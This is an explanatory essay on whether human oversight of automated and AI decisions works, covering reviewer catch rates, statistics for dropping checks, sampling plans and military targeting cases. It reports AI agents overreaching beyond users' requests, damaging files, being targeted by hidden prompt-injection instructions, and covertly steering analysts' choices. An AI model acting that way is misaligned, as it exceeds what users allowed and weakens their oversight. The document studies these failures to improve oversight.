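Many laws and policies respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green starts from evidence, like the experiments above, which suggests that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. If so, the requirement leaves a faulty system about as dangerous as before but makes it look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the person who approved each decision. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, with both subject to public review before adoption.

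In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional data analysts each analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices of method, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But the agent had much of the real authority, and someone reading the analysts' explanations would seldom have known it was involved.

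The main reply to Green is that checks fail because they are badly designed, and that better ones work. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users don't approve everything by reflex, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

This comparison supports the reply less strongly than it may seem to, because a rejection rate doesn't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Users may reject a good plan because they have changed their minds, and most single actions are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The difference still makes sense, because users know what they want better than the agent does and can use that knowledge when they read a plan, while the agent often understands a technical command better than they do. The judges who beat the algorithm had the same kind of advantage that users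 have when reading plans.

Better evidence for the reply comes from an experiment in which people caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who approved or denied each action individually stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

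Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The plain wording probably helped people catch unwanted actions, but those actions were also common and the session was short, so the experiment can't show how much the wording contributed. Even so, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

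### What raises the catch rate

Clearer prompts should matter most for technical work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a program's setup script, for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned the prompts off or otherwise let the agent act without asking. The practitioner study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise recommends showing an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

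Another common proposal is to ask reviewers about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that a system that asks about every action can be less safe than one that asks only about the riskiest. Yan's experiment did not support this result over a short session. In one group, an AI model let eight safe actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the user. People in that group stopped 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than people who saw all 18. The benefit may appear only after dozens of prompts, when Anthropic's testers performed worst.

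Letting people set rules in advance worked badly. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. After adjustment, the share of unwanted actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. People in all three groups felt equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a human check works, much as Green feared.

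Feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The programmers then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Skill probably matters too. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

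Reminders to pay attention have a less encouraging record. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts to its driver-assistance system, after American regulators found that the design did not keep drivers engaged. Four months later, the regulators opened an investigation into the updated system (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*).

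*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and barring people from giving approvals that benefit them. Planted errors would give an organization the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. They might also raise the catch rate by making errors less rare. In the signal detection example, a reviewer who saw errors in 20% of outputs instead of 2% would catch 62% of them instead of 17%, provided the planted errors looked like real ones. However, there would be many more outputs to review and somewhat more false alarms.

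## How much good performance shows that a check can be dropped?

The cost formula implies that a company should drop the invoice check once the program's error rate is below about 1.3%. But the company can only estimate that rate from a record of reviewed cases, and a record without errors may come from an excellent system or from a mediocre one that happened to make no errors in those cases.

A rule from medical statistics shows how bad the system could still be. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is given by

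(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. It works well when *n* is above 30.

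The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a fraction *d*, the bound rises to 3/(*d·n*). The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

| Cases with no error noticed | Upper bound, perfect reviewer | Upper bound, reviewer who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
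| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.07% |

A company can decide whether to keep a particular reviewer without knowing the catch rate. In the cost formula, *p* × *d* is how often the reviewer finds an error. If the reviewer finds no errors in *n* reviews, that rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the review costs more than it saves once *n* exceeds 3*L*/*c*, which is 375 invoices or 37,500 contracts.

Such a record justifies dropping the reviewer, but it doesn't show that the system is accurate. If the contract clerk catches 15% of errors, 37,500 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 1,900. At that rate, a reviewer who caught 60% of errors would cost $4 per contract and prevent an average of $16 in losses.

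The bound is also pessimistic. For someone who starts with no idea of the error rate, a standard formula puts the expected rate after *n* clean cases at 1/(*n* + 2), about a third of the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using the 95% bound in later decision calculations may backfire, and a company that put it into the cost formula would keep some checks that lose money. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Adding the bounds for ten programs amounts to assuming that all ten error rates are close to their bounds at once.

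The rule can also be too optimistic if a company tests several systems and then picks the one with the best record. Among 20 systems that are each wrong 0.1% of the time, about one will get through 3,000 cases without an error by luck.

### The limits of testing

For the most dangerous uses, no feasible amount of testing is enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years.

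Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They also calculated that, given no other evidence, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for another *s* hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand. Other evidence can help, such as a good record with similar products, but an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours must practically believe in a million-hour lifetime before the test to conclude it afterwards.

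Testing takes less time when a system makes few decisions and engineers can simulate them quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that takes one input a day and can be tested ten times a second needs about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million years. Somebody must still establish whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computing had allowed much longer simulated tests, but wrote that doubts about the test set-up then matter more. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

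Most office decisions don't need to meet a standard close to aviation's, but when errors are occasionally disastrous, even invoice processing can require more evidence than a company can collect. In the earlier example, one error in 10,000 cost $50 million. If the program is wrong 0.5% of the time, that is one disaster per two million invoices. To show that disasters are no more frequent than that, the company would need to process six million invoices without one. It could instead limit the harm while it collects evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers of self-driving cars deploy in stages and use each period of safe driving to tighten the prediction for the next.

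### Why a clean record can mislead

A record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car with a clean winter record that moves on to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, under a deliberately cautious method, 1,000 driving situations handled without failure in winter count as only about 120 in summer. The winter record is still useful evidence, but counting it in full would overstate what the assessor knows. An organization that moves a system from easy cases to hard ones has less reason than this assessor to trust the old record, because the new cases are more likely to cause failures.

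Errors also come in clusters, so cases are not independent. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so when a supplier changes its invoice layout, the program may misread every invoice from that supplier in every office. Suppose a program has read 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers without error, and it either can or cannot read a given supplier's layout. The company then has only 30 observations for predicting how the program will handle new suppliers, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

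A test that Anthropic commissioned shows how easily repeated trials can make evidence look stronger than it is. An outside firm tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if all ten runs of a scenario tend to have the same result, the bound is closer to 4%. Neither figure covers attackers who invent new kinds of scenario.

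Adding a second program as a check helps less than multiplying the two programs' error rates would suggest. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

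An update creates a further problem, because the record of good performance comes from the old version. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except running the repaired software for a long time without trouble. The Anthropic comparison also included a competing product from OpenAI. OpenAI released a new version of it the week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

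Strictly, then, the count should restart at zero after each update. A reviewer who reads 100 cases a day needs 300 working days to reach 30,000, so if the supplier updates the system every three months, no version will be in use long enough to establish a bound of 0.01%. The company could carry over part of the old record if it has good reason to think the new version is no worse, but it should decide how much to carry over before it sees the new results.

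### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors never enter even a carefully kept record. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Its data came from loans that human officers had decided, so it showed whether an applicant repaid only if an officer had granted the loan, including loans the software would have refused. When the software would have granted a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment to observe. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

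Suppose loan officers decided 1,000 applications, and the software would have approved 600, of which the officers approved 500. If 25 of those 500 borrowers defaulted, the software would look good, but nobody knows whether the other 100 applicants would have repaid. The software's default rate could have been anywhere from 4.2%, if all 100 had repaid, to 20.8%, if all 100 had defaulted.

The problem remains when the software makes the decisions, because no one learns how the applicants it refused would have turned out. A reliable borrower it wrongly turns down looks the same in the records as a bad risk. Similarly, when a program passes a scan as normal and no radiologist reads it, a missed tumour may stay out of the records until the patient falls ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives more examples from hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

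Statistical methods can fill the gap only under strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results when the recorded data account for who was selected and every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. Otherwise, it can give only a range for some measures. A loan officer who has met the applicants often knows things that are not in the file, so usually only the range is justified.

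### Shadow mode and randomized trials

A cautious organization can begin with shadow mode, in which the system runs alongside the people who still decide, but its answers have no effect. This puts nobody at risk, and the organization can also test the system on past cases. Shadow mode shows how often the system and the people disagree, and on which kinds of case, so experts can study those cases closely. It does not show who was right about a refused loan, and it misses errors that the system and the people share. It also can't show how people will behave once they see the system's answers and begin to rely on them.

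A randomized trial gives stronger evidence, because some cases are actually handled without the check. The organization randomly assigns cases to be handled with or without it and compares the results. Dropping a check is usually meant to save time or money, so the trial only needs to show that results without the check are not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority trial, and Swedish researchers ran one on AI-supported mammography.

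The margin largely determines how big the trial must be. If both procedures let through errors in 1% of cases, a trial with the usual settings (97.5% one-sided confidence and an 80% chance of success) needs about 6,200 cases in each group to rule out an increase of half a percentage point, and about 155,000 to rule out an increase of a tenth of a point. A trial of feasible size therefore gives little information about rare disasters. Small permitted losses can also add up if an organization removes several checks in turn and compares each new procedure only with the one before it.

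Randomization solves part of the selective-labels problem. D'Amour explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that compare people deciding with and without AI advice. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of applicants who would default if they got a loan. If fewer borrowers default in one group, that group must have refused more of the bad risks, even though nobody saw what the refused applicants would have done. Together with the number of loans each group granted, this is enough to compare the groups on both kinds of mistake, lending to people who default and refusing people who would have repaid. The argument assumes that who or what approved a loan doesn't affect whether the borrower repays it.

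### Permanent random sampling

A trial covers one version of the system during one period. To notice later changes, an organization can keep sending a random sample of decisions to careful review for as long as the system runs. The sample must include cases where errors would otherwise go unnoticed, such as scans that the program passed as normal. A bank would have to grant a few randomly chosen loans that the system would have refused, and accept that some borrowers won't repay, because rereading an application can't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

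Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, reviewers check 1% of them, and the error rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%. The system now makes about 100 errors a day, and the 100 decisions that reviewers check contain one on average. Over three days they check 300 decisions. The chance that none of these is an error is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing an error within three days.

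But one error is weak evidence of a rise, because even at the old rate there was a 26% chance of finding one in three days. A better rule is to raise the alarm when a week's 700 sampled decisions contain at least three errors. This detects the jump 97% of the time and gives a false alarm about twice a year. In the first week after the jump, the system makes about 700 errors, nearly all of them outside the sample.

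This assumes that reviewers recognize every error in the sample. If they catch only 13.6%, they need about 22 days instead of three for a 95% chance of noticing even one, and by then the system has made about 2,200 errors. Since the sample is small, the organization can give reviewers time to read it slowly. A uniform sample is also slow to detect problems confined to one part of the organization. If the rise affects only a branch that handles 200 decisions a day, the sample includes two of them daily, and even reviewers who recognize every error need 150 days instead of three. The organization should therefore sample small or dangerous categories more heavily.

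Sampling can also determine when to resume full review. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes a rule that Harold Dodge devised for factory inspection in 1943. Inspectors examine every item until a set number in a row have no defects, then examine only a fraction, and return to examining every item as soon as they find a defect. Because this rule made factories switch back and forth too often, Dodge and a colleague later let sampling continue unless a second defect followed soon after the first. A 1955 version reduces the sampling rate in steps as more items pass without a defect.

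Dodge's rule limits the average share of outgoing items that are defective, provided that inspectors catch and correct every defect in the items they examine. With a required run of 3,000 clean items and a 1% sample after that, his formula gives a limit of about 0.09%, however bad the process is, but it assumes that the defect rate is stable. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that there is still a limit without that assumption, which is about 3.2% with the same settings. Reaching that limit would require a process that fails on every item whenever sampling begins and works perfectly during full inspection. Few machines behave like that, but fraudsters who learn when a bank has relaxed its checks might come closer. Sampling 10% instead of 1% would reduce this worst case to about 0.3%.

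## How have armed forces changed who decides to fire?

An air-defence unit may go years without facing a real attack, so an army has to decide how far to trust an automated system on a much shorter record than a bank or factory would have. The United States has faced that decision with two very similar systems, the Army's Patriot, which protects troops and bases on land, and the Navy's Aegis, which protects ships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire interceptor missiles at threats without a human order.

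Kahn and colleagues found that the two systems have nearly the same modes. Crews can identify each radar track (the computer's record of one moving object) by hand or let the computer do it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a person orders each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. The two services prepared their crews for this choice very differently.

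| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the computer's classification | Several sailors take part, and can work by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty |
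| Best-known disaster | Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people | A cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, killing 290 people |

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it can more easily confuse one kind of object with another. Early studies that Hawley took part in found the mode unsuitable against aircraft.

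In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each interception. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down. Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot and came to rely on the automatic mode without good reason. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

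This is unusually direct evidence that an institution changed its practice because it trusted a system, although it comes from someone who had argued against the change. The Army's confidence was based on a weak record. The physicist Theodore Postol told Congress in 1992 that video of the interceptors indicated a high miss rate. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have revealed little about how Patriot would respond to friendly aircraft.

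Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished paper that year. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

### The shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot missile system's 11 engagements (18%) hit allied aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 52%.

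The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted another check before any further shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18, happened under this new rule. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker picked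 up the F-18 instead.

The standby rule had restored a human action to the process without requiring anyone to decide whether to fire at the target. In semi-automatic mode, somebody would have had to order a shot at that particular track. Under the standby rule, an order to prepare was also an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, so the order could not work as an approval step.

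Semi-automatic mode would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in that mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. Hawley argues that a system like Patriot in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crews were formally allowed to refuse, but they had learned to react quickly and not to question the classification.

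The work also made it hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, as the simulator experiments on complacency had also found. He considers it unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

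### What changed after the shootdowns

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, reacted first. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get that authorization, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No unit fired again, and Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

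An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight of engagement decisions to the chain of command. It also began to train crews on cases like those of 2003 and to teach them how to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and its personnel system still reassigned people before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

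### When the system was right and the crew wrong

The Navy's more cautious approach did not prevent a worse disaster. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft before the ship fired.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a harmful bias against automation. But the crew may have misread the display, since there is little sign that anyone considered the correct information and rejected it. Having several people identify a track also protects less than it seems to, because the same expectation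 or mistaken report can mislead them all.

Three years later, the instruction in a Navy manual was still that if an aircraft did not identify itself as friendly and time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Human procedures also need a default for when there is no time to investigate.

Two disasters can't show which service's approach is safer. That would require knowing how many correct decisions each approach produced and how many attacks each would have missed. The disasters do show why telling crews to be more sceptical is only a partial remedy, since the Patriot crews needed to doubt a wrong classification but the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to believe a correct one.

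### What the Maven Smart System speeds up

Patriot and Aegis mostly respond to something already approaching. Planning an attack involves more steps before anyone fires. Armed forces must find a target, identify it, choose a unit and a weapon, and approve the strike. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, brings much of this work into one program.

According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, and drafts options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything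 app*). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners can now do in minutes what used to take hours or days.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Kahn's co-author Emelia Probasco, gives the best-known measure of the effect. It reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

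With Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

None of these numbers shows that the military removed an approval. Most of the 2,000 people in the older cell presumably had no power to approve a strike, and instead gathered, compared and passed on information. But each time one person handed a file to another, someone had a chance to notice a problem. An organization that replaces such a staff with software loses those informal checks, even if it still requires every formal approval.

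A high rate of strikes doesn't reveal how long people considered each one. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. Over the first month the average was about 430 a day. One officer approving all of them in a 12-hour shift would have had 100 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing the work would have had almost 17 minutes. The public doesn't know how many reviewers there were, so it can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

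When decisions are made faster, real authority can still shift to the software and staff proposing the targets, as it did when the insurance officer's caseload grew. How much this matters depends on how good the proposals are. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts (Air Force Times). Those figures are too old to describe the version the military used in Iran. They also cover only how well Maven recognized objects in images, whereas the most notorious error of the war seems to have begun in a database.

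### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. The school shares a block with a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its site was originally part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016.

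The military preliminarily found that US Central Command, which ran the war, had relied for the coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency records, which still treated the school building as belonging to the base (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), summarizing earlier reporting). An analyst had flagged the site in 2019, but the systems were not connected and the people preparing the strike missed the note, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

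Image specialists could also have caught the mistake by comparing old and new satellite pictures of the site, where they could have seen new walls and a separate entrance. The comparison was optional, and military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had requested it. Without it, a reviewer looking at the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt that the building was a military target. Semafor's sources blamed the mistake on people rather than AI.

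Bloomberg's later reporting complicates that conclusion. In September 2026 it cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who said that outdated intelligence and images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed these findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was only one of several causes. In October, Bloomberg reported that the review had been almost finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (Crust News).

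No published official finding shows that AI caused the strike. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that Maven made an error, or that planners trusted it to do checks it was not doing. The second explanation better fits what is known about the database. If the record was wrong, software that used it quickly and accurately would still have sent missiles to the school. A slower process with more analysts might have sent them there too, but it would have given people more time to find the 2019 note or ask for new images. The staffing cuts would also have weakened the human checks even if the Pentagon had never bought Maven.

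A separate inquiry for the United Nations Human Rights Council concluded that the missiles had been aimed at the school. Its experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The US government rejected their report (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

Sources disagree about how many people died. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The UN experts attributed at least 178 deaths to two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which also leaves 156 for Minab. Bloomberg reported at least 123 children killed. The Associated Press cited Iranian state media for a total of 168 dead, while the American broadcaster KEYT cited them for 168 children and 14 adults.

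### The claims about Lavender

It is unclear how closely people reviewed each target in the American cases. There are specific claims about this for Israel's war in Gaza, though the Israeli military disputes them. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

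According to these officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then approved general use of the lists and no longer required officers to examine why the program had marked someone. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

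The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's account relies on anonymous witnesses, and the public has no records of individual reviews that could show which account is correct.

If the officers' account is right, the check was removed, not just made faster. The sample was probably large enough to measure the error rate. In a sample of 400 cases, for example, a result of 90% correct would be accurate to within about three percentage points. However, the staff could compare the program's answers only with their own judgement of the intelligence, which may also have been wrong. If the program was 90% correct, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who did not belong on it.

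Knowing the error rate did not make it acceptable. Under the cost formula, a 10% error rate and a loss measured in lives would justify hours of review for each name. The 20-second check was also poorly suited to the likely errors. It could catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian, so it would have caught almost none of the most important kind of error.

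### What American policy requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised January 2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

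An autonomous weapon normally has to pass a special review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

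The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the special review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The second exemption covers the main job of Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode. The Pentagon had a clear reason to want it, since a ship that needed human approval for every interception would be defenceless against a volley of missiles. But the exemption also frees the systems with the longest record of mistaken shootdowns from the review that a new autonomous weapon would need.

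When a person picks a target from Maven's suggestions and sends a cruise missile there, the missile does not count as autonomous under the directive, however little that person knew about the target. The directive mainly governs what a weapon does after activation, and by then much of the real authority may have passed to the software that proposed the target.

The word "appropriate" is also open to wide interpretation. Hawley recalls that air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement made little difference because officials considered it met as long as there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

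Congress has used parts of its annual defense laws to find out how the Pentagon applies the policy. The fiscal 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 law requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. These reports may help Congress supervise new weapons, but a count of approved weapons would not show how carefully officers examine Maven's suggestions.

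The Pentagon has also been slow to staff the office it chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the month the Iran war began, the office had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### When speed is worth the risk

Missile defence offers the best argument for speed. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he accepts that people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles and that supervising the system too closely could stop it from doing its job. A decision that comes too late lets the missile through. Attackers sometimes have little time as well, for example when a mobile launcher is about to move. The *Vincennes* case also shows that a hasty human decision can be worse than the machine's.

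Better software could also prevent some errors people miss. Some targeting experts want to connect the military's databases and have a program compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps, so that a person can look into any discrepancy (The Decoder). This check might have flagged the school in Minab.

Critics reply that human review becomes nominal when targets arrive faster than people can verify them. Witnesses raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in Iran had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. The war was still going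 on after almost nine months and many thousands of strikes.

The critics' argument is strongest for fixed targets that planners choose in advance. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compare old and new images of a building. Fifty analysts could then check 1,000 buildings in a 40-hour week before a war begins. That effort is small compared with the harm from hitting one school, and it doesn't delay the attack. A Patriot crew has no time for such a check when a missile is approaching.

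Armed forces could test whether their reviews are more than a formality by planting errors in an exercise. For example, they could add schools and hospitals with outdated records to a long list of military targets and have officers review it at wartime speed.

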